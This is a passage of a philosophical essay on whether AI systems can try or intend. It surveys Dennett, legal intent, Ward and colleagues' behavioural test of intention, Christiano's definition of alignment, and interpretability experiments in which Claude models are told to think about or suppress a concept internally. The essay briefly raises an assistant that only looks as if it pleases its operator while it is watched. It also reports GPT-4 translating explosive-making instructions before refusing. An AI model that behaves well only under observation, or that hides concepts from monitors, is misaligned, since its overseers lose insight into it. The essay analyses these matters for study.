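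A defender of premise 2 might instead claim that trying, like practical wisdom, is a power that no regularity can capture. Groff and Symons think that a wise person's judgements don't form a regular sequence, even one that we could describe with probabilities, so no rule could capture them, however long. This helps them against the reply that a trained network might behave wisely without containing any rule about geraniums. But nerve cells seem to work in regular ways, so the same reasoning might appear to show that people can't be wise either.

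Groff and Symons avoid this by rejecting the view that regularities are basic. They hold that things behave as they do because of their powers, and that laws only describe the results. On this view, both natural things and artefacts have powers. Anyone who uses it to explain how people can try, even though their cells seem to behave regularly, would still have to explain why a machine whose circuits seem to behave regularly could not.

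### What the sceptics say about current systems

Baker and Jaeger make claims about machines in general. Other writers make claims only about the systems of their time, and those claims can go out of date.

Wong himself does not deny that machines can act. He says we should ask whether a system can act at all before asking whether something it did was an action, and that we need to look at both its behaviour and its inner workings. Behaviour alone can mislead us. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of moving shapes, and viewers described the shapes as if they were agents. It is also hard to use knowledge of a system's inner workings without assuming that all agents work like us.

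Wong applies both approaches to ChatGPT and says his points also cover Gemini, Claude and Llama. In one study he cites, people who chatted with GPT-4 judged it human 54% of the time, compared with 67% for real people. He also thinks training with rewards seems to give a model goals of its own "in some sense". But when he wrote, models did badly on more specific tests of reasoning, such as the visual puzzles of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). In people, general competence rests on the specific skills that such tests measure. Wong takes this mismatch, and our poor understanding of how the networks work, as grounds for doubt.

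The ARC Prize Foundation has since reported, in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026), that the model has a verified score of 97.5% on the first version of ARC. This removes one of Wong's reasons for doubt about the newest models. It doesn't show that they can try, because solving puzzles is only indirect evidence of trying, and Wong's question about how the networks produce their results remains.

In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) say that "current AI systems" lack both basic agency and autonomy. Their examples include ChatGPT and other language models, networks trained with rewards, and self-driving vehicles. They leave open whether future systems could have basic agency, and do not think it requires consciousness.

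Formosa and colleagues use "autonomy" to mean setting goals for oneself, choosing among worthwhile options and reflecting critically on one's values. People can try to do things without any of these. Formosa and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which a man trapped in a pit can choose only whether to drink a drop of water now or later. He may not be autonomous, but he can try to drink, and presumably he has tried to climb out. They also compare AI systems to people who had values imposed on them by growing up under oppression, but those people also have intentions.

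That leaves basic agency, which they describe as responding to one's surroundings in pursuit of a goal. They deny that AI systems have it because the systems optimise objectives that engineers specified in advance, react mechanically to prompts and can't learn from experience as it happens. This is a fair description of a simple chatbot but a less accurate one of an AI agent that works with tools for hours.

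Suppose a shop owner asks such an agent to find out why customers can't pay on her website. The agent reads the error logs and suspects the database. A test shows that the database is fine, so the agent checks the payment service and finds an expired certificate. It keeps notes in a file because the model can't process the whole history at once. Finally, it installs a new certificate, makes a test payment and stops.

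The owner supplied this goal that morning, no engineer having specified it in advance, and the agent worked out the steps. The agent also changed its approach because of what it found, which is learning of a sort. But the network's settings normally stay the same throughout, so the agent will start over next time unless someone saves its notes. Barandiaran and Almendros compare a language model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on photographs and written instructions. The comparison suits the agent well, but the hero spends the whole film trying to find his wife's killer, which suggests that one can try without being able to form new memories.

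Barandiaran and Almendros considered agents like this one. They list memory, planning, self-correction, tools and cooperation with other agents as ways of extending a language model, and they accept that these bring it closer to meeting their third condition. But they say that a model never realises it has made a mistake unless someone prompts it. This is no longer true of models that write out their working and correct it within a single reply.

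They add that errors can pile up when no human is checking. In their example, an agent follows a cake recipe with 98% accuracy and puts eggshells, salt and flour in the fridge. If each step of a 50-step job has a 98% chance of going right and errors go uncorrected, the whole job will go right only about 36% of the time. An agent that regularly completes long jobs must therefore either make very few errors or notice and correct them. If it notices and corrects them, it is doing something that looks a lot like trying to avoid mistakes, which Baker said no machine could do.

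An agent that works for hours still does not meet the other two conditions. It does not produce or sustain itself, and an expired certificate is bad for the shop owner, not for the agent. The objection that AI systems only react is therefore much weaker than it was, but the objection that their goals are not their own is unchanged.

### Meaning something by what one says

Baker also concluded that if machines have no intentions, they can't assert things, ask questions or make promises, because these are all intentional actions. On this view, when a chatbot produces the sentence "Your parcel will arrive on Tuesday", it hasn't told the customer anything, though perhaps the company has.

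A Kantian could reach the same conclusion from the comparison with the watch. Speakers pursue aims of their own when they inform, warn or amuse people. An artefact, like a watch, has only its makers' purposes, so it can't be a speaker. If engineers built something with its own purposes, it would be more like an organism. This argument shares its main premise with Jaeger's, and the woman with the artificial cells is a difficulty for both, because if she could still try to solve a crossword, she could presumably also speak, for instance to ask for a pencil.

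Another argument is that speakers must understand what other people think. On Grice's analysis, someone who tells a listener something intends the listener to recognise her intention. If language models have no grasp of what people think, they can't intend this. But this standard may be too high even for people. Most children do not pass the usual tests of understanding false beliefs until they are about four, although they ask for things and answer questions long before then. Either children understand more than the tests reveal, or communicating takes less understanding than Grice thought. If it takes less, failing to understand other minds as adults do would not stop a model from communicating in a simple way.

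Some writers go further and say that words produced without intention are meaningless. In 1982 the literary theorists Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels imagined someone finding a stanza by Wordsworth written in the sand and then seeing a wave leave the next stanza below it. They argued that if nobody meant the marks, they only look like words. Jaeger makes a related point about language models, drawing on the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. He says that a word's meaning depends on what a speaker intends to communicate and how a listener interprets it.

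This seems too strong as a claim about sentences. A departure board intends nothing, but when it shows "Platform 4" it gives passengers information, and they would be right to complain if the train left from platform 9. The sign has a meaning because of the conventions of English and because the railway set up the board to inform people. A chatbot's sentence about a parcel can have a meaning in the same way, even if the chatbot means nothing by it.

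But a company's intentions explain its chatbot's output less well than the railway's intentions explain the board's. Railway staff decided what kinds of message the board could display, whereas a chatbot may produce a sentence that nobody at the company has considered or would endorse. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible after its website's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. That ruling does not settle who, if anyone, made the statement, because an airline is also responsible for what its clerks tell passengers, even though the clerks are the ones who say it.

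Barandiaran and Almendros offer another explanation of why chatbots seem to talk to us. They think people complete the conversation themselves, much as they might imagine an absent friend's replies. The chatbot's words are real, but there is no other agent behind them, so Barandiaran and Almendros call the chatbot a "phantom". This may be right about someone who confides in a chatbot, but it works less well when the exchange has to achieve something the human did not have in mind.

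Suppose the agent repairing the shop's website needs a password and writes to an engineer to ask for it. The engineer sends the password for the wrong server. The agent finds that it doesn't work and writes again to explain which server it meant. The purpose of the first message was to get the engineer to do something, and the second corrected his misunderstanding. We would naturally say that the agent asked him for the password. We might call this a rudimentary speech act, just as Baker called a dog's first-person perspective rudimentary.

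A sceptic can reply that the agent is imitating the many requests in its training text. It surely learned to make requests from them, but children also learn from hearing other people ask for things. The case for calling the second message a request is much stronger if the message depended on what the engineer had misunderstood than if the agent would have sent the same reminder whatever he did. Even that dependence would not show that the agent wanted him to recognise its intention, as Grice's analysis requires.

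Premise 2 doesn't depend on whether models can mean things in Grice's sense, since the dog that whimpers to get a door opened can do things by trying without meaning anything in that sense. If the sceptic argues only that models lack the special intentions behind speech, the agent might still have tried to repair the website. If she argues, as Baker did, that models cannot speak because they have no intentions of any kind, she needs another argument that they have none.

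## Accounts that attribute intention without requiring endeavour

The argument that AI systems have no intentions also depends on premise 1, which says that a system can try or intend only if it has capacities exercisable by endeavour. Philosophers, computer scientists and lawyers have proposed accounts of intention that don't mention such capacities. If one of these accounts is right, premise 1 may be false. But an account can require something very like trying without using the word "try", so we have to check what each one requires.

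### The intentional stance

We could predict what an alarm clock will do from the physics of its parts, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the physical stance. It is much easier to take what he called the design stance and assume that the clock will work as designed and ring at seven. In his intentional stance, we treat something as having beliefs and desires, and predict that it will do what is rational given them. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, gives the example of a dehydrated animal. We assume that it wants to drink and believes there is water where it can see some, so we predict that it will go there, unless it also believes that there is a predator by the water.

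For Dennett, anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and in detail by attributing beliefs and desires to it really does have them. They need not be separate items in its brain or circuits. The word "intend" applied to Grice's nut-storing creature for a similar reason, because it helped to explain what the creature did. On Dennett's account, a chess program has beliefs and desires too. Its opponent can't calculate what its circuits will do, but she can often predict its next move by supposing that it wants to take her bishop.

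Frankish applies this approach to chatbots. Nobody could use the physical stance on a network with billions of settings, and the design stance lets us predict only that the chatbot will reply appropriately, not what it will say. In an informal test, he asked ChatGPT where the novelist Balzac was married, and it named Berdychiv, in Ukraine. When he then asked whether Balzac was in Rome on his wedding day, it said no. We could have predicted this answer by supposing that the chatbot understood the question and believed what it had just said about Berdychiv. Frankish chose Dennett's approach partly to give language models the benefit of the doubt, but he still concludes that they have only a limited range of mental states.

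An obvious objection is that this kind of prediction is too easy. We can predict a thermostat by supposing that it wants the room to be at 20 degrees and believes the room is colder. Dennett accepts the thermostat as a very simple case, but he says we should take the intentional stance only when it lets us predict things we couldn't feasibly predict otherwise, and that we shouldn't attribute more detailed beliefs than our predictions need. A thermostat can't distinguish a room from a fish tank, so it can't have beliefs about rooms.

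This reply reduces what we attribute to the thermostat without showing that it has no beliefs at all. Dennett thought any line between systems that really have beliefs and systems we merely find it convenient to treat as having them would be arbitrary. We can still ask how much a system differs from a thermostat. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, says a system has agency to the extent that it adapts its behaviour robustly, in a range of environments, to achieve coherent goals. A thermostat responds to one quantity by doing one thing, so it has very little agency.

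What we can feasibly predict also depends on who we are. Dennett imagined Martians who could predict everything people do from physics alone. They could predict each finger movement of a stockbroker ordering shares by telephone. But they would miss a real pattern in what he was doing unless they also saw that he could have placed the same order in countless other ways, with the same effect on the market.

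The Martians miss a pattern, the same end reached by different means, that we also look for when we want to know whether someone is trying. Frankish explicitly connects desire with trying. He says, roughly, that to desire something is to be disposed to respond in ways that would be appropriate if one were trying to bring it about. A system could fit this description without trying, provided that it behaved as if it were. But anyone who thinks that the right pattern of behaviour is enough for wanting would need a special reason to deny that it is enough for trying. If Dennett is right, then, premise 1 may well be true, but many machines meet its requirement, so premise 2 is false.

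### Starting from what chatbots appear to do

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, reach a much bolder conclusion than Frankish, and they don't rely on Dennett's theory or on any other theory of what a mind is. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. ChatGPT understands and answers questions, as anyone who uses it can observe.
2. Answering a question is an action, and things that act normally have intentions. Things with intentions have goals, and things that choose actions to reach their goals can reason.
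3. So ChatGPT has intentions and goals, and it can reason.

They defend the first step by comparing it with how we judge people. Anyone fluent in Mandarin, they argue, can find out whether Nora speaks it by talking with her, without first settling what a language is. They also deny that behaving like a person is all there is to having a mind. Finding Jones standing over a corpse with a knife is strong evidence that he is the murderer, even though he could be innocent. Similarly, they say, conversations with ChatGPT are strong evidence that it understands us, and the mere possibility of a mindless mimic doesn't weaken that evidence.

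The comparison with Jones also suggests an objection, which is that the conversations are weaker evidence than they seem. Finding Jones with the knife is good evidence partly because innocent people rarely stand over corpses holding knives. But engineers train language models to continue text that people wrote, so their replies would resemble a person's whether or not they had intentions. Cappelen and Dever challenge sceptics to name some feature that minds need and language models lack, and they reply to eight suggestions, but someone can make this objection without claiming that any such feature is missing.

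Premise 1 could be true even if Cappelen and Dever are right about ChatGPT. They infer intentions from actions, so they give no example of a system that intends but can't do anything. They mention the view that any mental state could be the only one a creature has. A creature whose only mental state was an intention would be a counterexample to premise 1. Cappelen and Dever say their argument is compatible with this view, but that nobody is likely to meet such a creature.

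### Commitment and attempts

Computer scientists have tried to define intention precisely enough to build it into a program. According to *Intention is commitment with expectation*, some logics treat intention as a basic notion, while others define it in terms of simpler ones. For example, *Intention is choice with commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) defines it in terms of beliefs, goals and conditions on when an agent may give up a goal.

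On this account, an agent has a persistent goal if it believes that something isn't yet true, wants it to become true, and will keep this goal until it believes that the thing has come true or never will. In a more flexible version, the agent can also drop the goal when its reason for having it disappears. To intend to do something is to have a persistent goal of having done it, where the agent believes just beforehand that it is about to do it. This belief condition excludes accidents, so a robot that intends to close a door hasn't carried out its intention if it backs into the door and knocks it shut.

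The definition is meant to fit three roles that Bratman gave to intentions. Suppose a robot intends to deliver a parcel to the third floor. It has to work out how to get there. It shouldn't adopt another plan that would keep it in the basement all day. It also has to track whether the delivery succeeded and be ready to try again if it failed.

The definition doesn't list trying as a requirement, but it does require that what the agent intends be its own act. A bride might have a persistent goal that the sun will shine on her wedding day and keep it until the day is over. She doesn't thereby intend it, because shining isn't something she does. This requirement is close to the object version of the endeavour condition.

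In a 1995 paper on communication between artificial agents, Cohen and Levesque also define an attempt. An agent attempts to bring about a result when it does something because it wants that result, while intending to achieve at least some lesser result that counts as an honest effort. A robot that asks someone to open a door wants the door open, but it may intend only that the person understand the request. On this definition, an agent can try to achieve something it wants but does not intend, as Bratman says his video game player does. But each attempt still contains an intention, so using attempts to test whether a machine has intentions would be circular, as it would be on Ludwig's account of trying.

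### Guaranteeing the outcome

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) define the intention with which an agent acts, not intentions for the future. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would be just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to produce that outcome too. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If Bob were going to get the money anyway, he would no longer want to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. He would still want to start it if Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he didn't intend to destroy the car.

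Their formal definition compares two quantities:

expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π̂, with Y fixed in W

The terms are as follows:

- **π** is the agent's policy, a rule that gives its action for whatever it observes.
- **π̂** is another policy that the agent could have followed.
- **Expected utility** is how well the agent expects to do on average, according to its own model of what causes what.
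- **Y** is the set of things whose outcomes we guarantee, by fixing them as they would have been under π.
- **W** is the set of circumstances in which we guarantee them.

Y and W must also be as small as possible, so that side effects don't count as intended. Y can include several outcomes because people often act for several reasons. For example, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to reduce her taxes, and no single reason would have been enough. She intends all three results, but she doesn't intend to receive the charity's newsletter, which is a side effect.

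The main worked example is a program that recommends videos and scores 1 if the user watches and 0 if not. Half the users like comedy and half like drama, but everyone watches addictive videos. The program shows addictive videos to everyone. The table compares this policy with always showing comedy.

| | Comedy fan | Drama fan | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addictive videos | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always comedy | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
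| Always comedy, but drama fans are guaranteed to watch | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Always showing comedy is worse than the program's actual policy if drama fans aren't guaranteed to watch. If they are, it is just as good, so the program intends drama fans to watch. Comparing the program's policy with always showing drama gives the same result for comedy fans. But suppose a user sometimes falls asleep with the app running, which also gives the program a high score. If this would happen whatever the program showed, the program doesn't intend it, however useful it is.

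Ward and colleagues prove that an agent doesn't intentionally cause an outcome that would be the same under every policy. So the woman who has just eaten lunch can't intend to digest it if she believes that she will digest it whatever she does. The object version gives the same result, although the definition doesn't mention trying. The definition depends on what the agent believes it can affect, as Aristotle's account of choice does. If she thought that she could digest her lunch by staring at her stomach, she could stare at it with the intention of digesting.

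We usually can't inspect an AI system's model of the world, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural definition of intention, in which an experimenter guarantees an outcome and sees whether the system acts differently. They prove that the two definitions agree if the system always does what is best for it, however its circumstances change, and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. They think GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023, came close enough to meeting these conditions for the test to be useful, but acknowledge that this is uncertain.

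In one demonstration, Ward and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to get the user to say "banana" once. When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. It agreed when the user suggested a banana, but went on hinting when the user suggested an apple. This is some evidence that it was steering towards the word "banana" rather than towards any fruit. In another demonstration, a user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help, but when he added that an ambulance was coming, it recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues conclude that it had intended him to get medical help.

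The test gave a stranger result when the user asked for a translation of French instructions for making the explosive C-4. GPT-4 translated them, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Taken at face value, this means GPT-4 had intended to teach him to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or that naming it made the model give more weight to avoiding harm. An experimenter could check by naming the explosive without saying that the user knew how to make it. If GPT-4 still refused, its earlier refusal wouldn't be evidence that it had intended to teach him.

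These demonstrations used a model that others have since overtaken, and they don't show how current models would behave. The difficulty with the C-4 example would remain for any system that responds to a message's wording as well as the facts in it.

### Whether acting differently is already a kind of endeavour

The behavioural definition requires that the system would have acted differently if the outcome had been guaranteed anyway. This might be called a weak form of endeavour, since we say a man was trying to open a jar partly because he stops twisting the lid once the jar is open.

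But things that nobody does by trying also meet this condition. Sweating keeps a man cool on a hot day, and he wouldn't sweat if something else were certain to keep him cool, but he isn't trying to sweat. A thermostat also meets the condition, since it leaves the heating off if sunshine is keeping the room warm. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their behavioural definition could apply to a very broad range of systems.

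The condition also fails in some cases where people do try. Holguín and Lederman's chess player tries her hardest to win only because her friend would notice if she didn't. If she were guaranteed to win even by playing lazily, she would still look for the best moves, because her friend would still notice laziness. So on the definition she doesn't intend to win, as Holguín and Lederman also say, even though she is trying to.

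The definition based on the agent's own model is more demanding, and sweat glands don't meet it because they don't compare policies. An agent that meets it chooses an action because it expects the action to bring something about, and on Ludwig's account that is already trying. A defender of premise 1 can therefore accept the definition and add that everything that satisfies it also tries. But she then can't use premise 1 to show that a machine has no intentions unless she first shows that it doesn't choose its actions this way.

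The agent version faces a further difficulty, because it requires a capacity that the system can successfully exercise. Suppose a robot leaves the factory with its motors unconnected. It compares two routes to the door and sends its wheels the command for the shorter one, expecting to arrive. By the definition, it sends the command with the intention of reaching the door, though it can't move at all. A defender could reply that the robot still succeeds in working out a route, and does so by trying. But she would then have to explain why the robot does this by trying when a thermostat doesn't adjust the heating by trying.

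### Scales instead of a threshold

We might deal with the thermostat case by treating agency as a matter of degree. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung describes agency on five scales, so a system can have more agency in one respect than in another.

| Scale | What it measures | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking certain states and returning to them when disturbed | A pocket calculator | A system that weighs up the likely outcomes of its actions |
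| Autonomy | Acting without a prompt, and learning | A television | A cat |
| Efficacy | Affecting the world without anyone's help | A person with locked-in syndrome | A robot that needs no supervision |
| Planning | Doing one thing because it makes a later one possible | A hard-wired routine | A system that plans far ahead |
| Intentionality | Acting for reasons | A bacterium | An adult human |

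Dung uses Dennett's test for the lowest level of goal-directedness, so bacteria and chess programs qualify. His standard for acting for reasons is much higher. He proposes that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons, then endorse or revise them. He leaves open whether a system could act for reasons in less sophisticated ways.

Endeavour doesn't match any one of these scales. A person with locked-in syndrome can hardly affect anything around her, but she can do mental arithmetic by trying, so low efficacy doesn't rule out trying. If the lowest level of goal-directedness were enough for trying, bacteria would try to do things. If trying required reflecting on one's reasons, a small child grabbing a slice of cake wouldn't be trying to get it. A defender of premise 1 would have to choose a level between these and explain why it matters.

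The scales are more useful for describing how systems change. Dung gives language models no efficacy on their own, because they only produce text. Running the same model in a loop with tools raises its efficacy a good deal, since it can then edit a website without anyone's help. This needn't change how well it reflects on its reasons.

### Intent in law

Courts often need a yes-or-no answer, so they have had to decide what counts as intent while philosophers still disagree. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, draws on this law to ask what intent could be in a machine. A person directly intends a result if it is the aim or purpose of what he does, even if he is unlikely to succeed. An assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss, but hits, has intended to kill. He would not meet Grice's condition that a person who intends something is sure of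 doing it. Under English law, a person can also intend the impossible if he thinks it is possible.

In *R v Mohan* (1976), which concerned an attempted crime, the court described intent as a decision to bring about the offence "insofar as it lies within the accused's power", whether or not the accused desired the result. This comes close to an endeavour condition, because someone who decides to do whatever he can to bring something about is at least ready to try.

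The law goes further and can treat side effects as intended. If someone blows up an aircraft to collect the insurance, knowing that the passengers are virtually certain to die, he isn't trying to kill them. Lawyers say that he obliquely intends their deaths, and in England this can be enough for murder. Ward and colleagues don't count such results as intended, so their definition would excuse the bomber as it excuses Bob for the car. The law has a different purpose, which is to stop people from escaping blame for deaths they knew they would cause just because they weren't aiming at them. But the bomber obliquely intends the deaths only because he was trying to do something else, so this isn't a case of intention without any endeavour.

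Direct and oblique intent both depend on what the accused foresaw. Ashton suggests that this could be easier to establish for an algorithm than for a person, because we can inspect the algorithm's predictions. He notes that some learning systems don't predict the results of their actions and only learn which actions tend to score well. His suggestion now looks optimistic for large neural networks, because even their designers often can't say how a network arrived at an output.

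Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent* (2026), argue that legal intent was never simply a report on someone's state of mind. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 Virginia case, a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm said he had been joking. The court held him to it because his words and conduct had given the buyer good reason to think he was serious. Courts also convict companies of crimes by treating an employee's intent as the company's. The law attributes intent in these cases to protect people who relied on what someone did or to hold a powerful organisation to account.

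Gervais and Nay think an AI system shouldn't be a legal person, but they treat it as a separate question whether a court should, for a particular purpose, treat the system's conduct as intentional. They suggest considering five factors: how far the system acts on its own initiative, whether it persists in a goal, whether its design leads people to rely on it, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and where it is deployed.

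Researchers tested persistence by asking an AI agent to build a small web server with a login system and sabotaging the work with missing software, file errors and other faults. In 50 trials the agent never switched to a different goal, even when it gave up. It almost never just repeated a failed command, and it usually tried another approach. Keeping to the goal may not be very surprising, since the program that runs an agent normally keeps the task in the text the model processes at every step. The changes of approach are better evidence of something like trying.

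But a court using the five factors wouldn't have to decide whether the agent was trying. Suppose a company installs one copy of a chatbot in an office and another in an app for children. The copies work identically, so presumably either both try to do things when people talk to them or neither does. Gervais and Nay would let a court treat the chatbot's conduct as intentional more readily in the children's app, because children are easier to manipulate and may become dependent on it. This reason concerns the children and the company, and it would still be a good reason if Baker were right that machines can't have intentions.

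They avoid an obvious unfairness by keeping responsibility with people. The company would answer for what its chatbot did, and the chatbot wouldn't be guilty of anything. Gervais and Nay reject proposals to hold AI systems criminally liable, since nobody can punish, deter or shame an AI system. For the same reason, we would learn little about premise 1 from such a ruling. A court can have good grounds for treating a chatbot's conduct as intentional, just as it has for treating a company's, without learning anything about what intention requires.

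### Alignment as trying to do what someone wants

Researchers who study whether AI systems are safe can't set the question aside so easily, because some of them define their goal in terms of "trying". In a 2018 blog post, "Clarifying 'AI alignment'", Paul Christiano called an AI system aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. He compared such a system to a human assistant who is doing his best.

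"Trying" here refers to the system's motives, not its knowledge or ability. In Christiano's example, an assistant buys apples because it thinks the operator likes them, but she prefers oranges. The assistant is still aligned because it was trying to do what she wanted, though it was mistaken about what that was. A more capable assistant that understood her perfectly but pursued something else would not be aligned.

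Christiano said that his definition was imprecise, partly because it isn't clear how to apply words like "motive" to an AI system. He warned against assuming that a system is trying to do whatever its training rewarded. Evolution selected people for having descendants, but most people aren't trying to have as many as possible. His warning also applies to Cappelen and Dever's argument that training can give a language model aims, much as evolution gave the heart the function of pumping blood. They say that ChatGPT acquired the aim of telling the truth by training on text whose writers mostly aimed at it. Dung agrees that language models have goals, but thinks we can best predict such models by attributing to them the goal of predicting text accurately. We can't tell from the training alone which description is right.

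Christiano's definition of alignment doesn't specify what intention requires, so it doesn't bear on premise 1. But it assumes that AI systems can try. If premise 2 were true, no present system could be aligned in this sense, however helpful it was, and improving a system's work wouldn't make it aligned.

Ward and colleagues' test is one way to define "trying" more precisely. Suppose an engineer tells the assistant that the operator already has plenty of apples, and it stops buying them. This suggests that it was buying apples so that she would have some. If the engineer then says that the operator prefers oranges, and the assistant buys oranges, it was probably buying apples only to give her what she wanted. An assistant that wanted the apples themselves would keep buying them. The test works only if the assistant believes what the engineer says. It also can't distinguish an assistant that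 wants to please the operator from one that only wants to look as if it does, since both would buy oranges, at least while somebody was watching.

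## What experiments show about language models acting on instruction

Swapping apples for oranges tests what goal an assistant is pursuing when it is already buying something. Researchers have also tested whether a language model can do something simply because it is asked to. In several of these experiments, the requested act takes place inside the model and never shows in its replies, so the task is more like keeping a name in mind than opening a jar.

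### What would count as evidence

A doctor who wants to know whether a patient can move his toe by trying might ask him to move it at some moments and keep it still at others. If it moves only when he means it to, that is some evidence that he can. She could then press on the toe to see whether he pushes harder. She might also reword the request, in case he is only reacting to the sound of a command.

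Evidence that a language model can do something by trying should show that the model does it when it has that aim and not otherwise, that it adjusts after a failure, and that the wording of the prompt alone does not explain the result.

The first feature isn't enough without the others. Grice's imaginary man blushes whenever he recognises a special grunt, so his blushes come and go as Grice wishes, but he isn't trying to blush. The wording of an instruction can also mislead. Many people's mouths water when they're told to think about biting into a lemon, and may water just as much when they're told not to.

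Wording is especially hard to rule out as an explanation for a language model's behavior, because instruction training adjusts the network to respond suitably to requests. The most useful experiments compare prompts that ask for different things in nearly the same words, and prompts that ask for the same thing in different words.

Experiments like these can help to show whether a model meets the endeavour condition, but not whether the condition is true, which depends on whether something could intend without being able to try. On the object version, a result matters only for the act tested. On the agent version, one success would be enough, since the system needs only one capacity that it can exercise by trying.

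### Thinking about one thing while writing another

A language model passes each token through a series of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which later layers use. Researchers can record the activations and look for patterns that go with a particular topic.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested nine Claude models made by his employer, Anthropic. He told each model to write out a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". For comparison, he also told it not to think about the word while writing the sentence. To find the activation pattern for a word, he recorded a model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about aquariums" and subtracted the average for other words. He then measured how closely the model's activations matched this pattern while it copied the sentence.

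In all nine models, the match was closer when Lindsey told the model to think about the word than when he told it not to. In most of them, the word's pattern was stronger than the patterns for unrelated words even when he told the model not to think about it. He got very similar results from Claude Opus 4.1, the newest model in the experiment, when he replaced the instruction with an incentive ("If you think about aquariums, you will be rewarded"), so the effect doesn't depend on one form of words.

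Lindsey also tried prompts that mentioned the word without asking the model to think about it. One promised a reward or a punishment if *Lindsey* thought about aquariums while the model wrote the sentence. With prompts like this, the gap between the positive and negative versions shrank or disappeared. This is good evidence that the gap depends on what the prompt asks the model to do, not just on "aquariums" and "rewarded" appearing together.

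The experiment did not test whether a model adjusts after failing, since the model got no feedback on how well it was doing. The gap may also have a less impressive explanation, because instruction training gives models plenty of practice in writing about whatever a user brings up. A model might start preparing to write about aquariums and hold back only because it was told to write nothing but the sentence. Lindsey thinks the mechanism is probably similar to the one a model uses to talk about a topic on request, and he accepts that his experiment does not rule out this explanation.

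The results from the last layer, where the network settles on its next token, count partly against it. In the older models, the pattern was still present there, which Lindsey compares to an impulse to speak. In Opus 4.1, the pattern had faded by that layer, so the model was not about to write "aquariums", though its earlier layers might still have been preparing to.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) calculated, for each word in a model's vocabulary, the activation pattern that makes the model more likely, on average, to produce that word next or later on. They could then read the activations at any point in the text by listing the words whose patterns were strongest there.

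Researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying out "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the top-ranked word in several layers was "orange". When they told it to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, "nine" appeared and then, in later layers, "seven". In a third task, Sonnet 4.5 had to silently count the characters in each line of a passage. After a line of 40 characters, the ranked words included "forty" and near misses such as 39 and 41.

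None of these words was in the instructions, so the model was not just echoing its prompt. But a person who glances at "3² − 2" may work it out without meaning to, and the same might be true of a model. Gurnee and colleagues therefore ran many trials in which they told models to think about a target, told them to ignore it, or gave no instruction about it. The target almost never appeared when there was no instruction. It appeared in a substantial share of trials when models were told to think about it, generally more in larger models. It appeared much less often when they were told to ignore it, but still more often than with no instruction, a result similar to that for students who tried not to think of a white bear.

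Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of this research for general readers, adds that the words "damn" and "failure" often appeared when Claude failed to suppress a forbidden concept. Anthropic suggests that Claude was recognising its own lapse, but the words might also appear just because people often write them after describing a failed attempt. Recognising a lapse would be a first step towards adjusting after a failure, but the important question is whether Claude then suppresses the concept better.

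The wording of the instruction also mattered. "Don't think about" suppressed a concept less well than "ignore" did, and a bare mention could activate a concept almost as strongly as an instruction to focus on it. This is compatible with Lindsey's results, because he measured the gap between positive and negative versions of a prompt. "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums" might both activate the concept strongly, which would leave no gap. So finding a concept in the activations is poor evidence of control, and it is better evidence if the concept appears more often after "think about it" than after "ignore it", because both prompts mention it.

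In another test, which never named the concept, Gurnee and colleagues gave a model an unfinished passage and asked for the next word. The model correctly supplied an adjective, but "adjective" never appeared in the list of words. When they asked instead what part of speech the next word would be, "adjective" appeared at three points while the model was reading the passage. So what the model represented depended on its task. But a library catalogue also returns different records for different queries, so this alone doesn't show that the model set itself to do anything.

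If these effects result from trying, then keeping a topic in mind while writing about something else is an act these models can pursue by endeavour. The object version of the condition would then not rule out their intending that act. The models would also satisfy the agent version, and premise 2, the claim that present AI systems have no capacities exercisable by endeavour, would be false. If the models only have a trained response to phrases such as "think about" and "ignore", the results don't bear on either version. People also have to learn what "think about" means, so showing that training produced the response doesn't settle which explanation is right. It would help to know whether a model can get better at controlling its activations when given feedback on how well it is doing.

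### Learning from a score

People can learn to change their brain activity by watching a display of it, as the volunteers in deCharms's scanner did. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, adapted this method to language models. They showed a model a series of sentences, each with a label computed from the model's activations. The label might depend, for example, on a pattern that separates morally good sentences from bad ones. They then asked the model to write a new sentence that would get a particular label. In a harder version, they supplied the sentence, so the model could get the label only by shifting its activations. They concluded that models can control some patterns in their activations, within limits.

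Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues object in *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) that the first task doesn't require control over activations. If the sentences with one label are about helping people, a model can get that label by writing another sentence about helping people. Anyone who had read the examples could do the same without knowing anything about the inside of the model. The harder version has a similar problem, because a model may prepare a kind sentence of its own before the researchers overwrite it. The same explanation made Lindsey's results uncertain.

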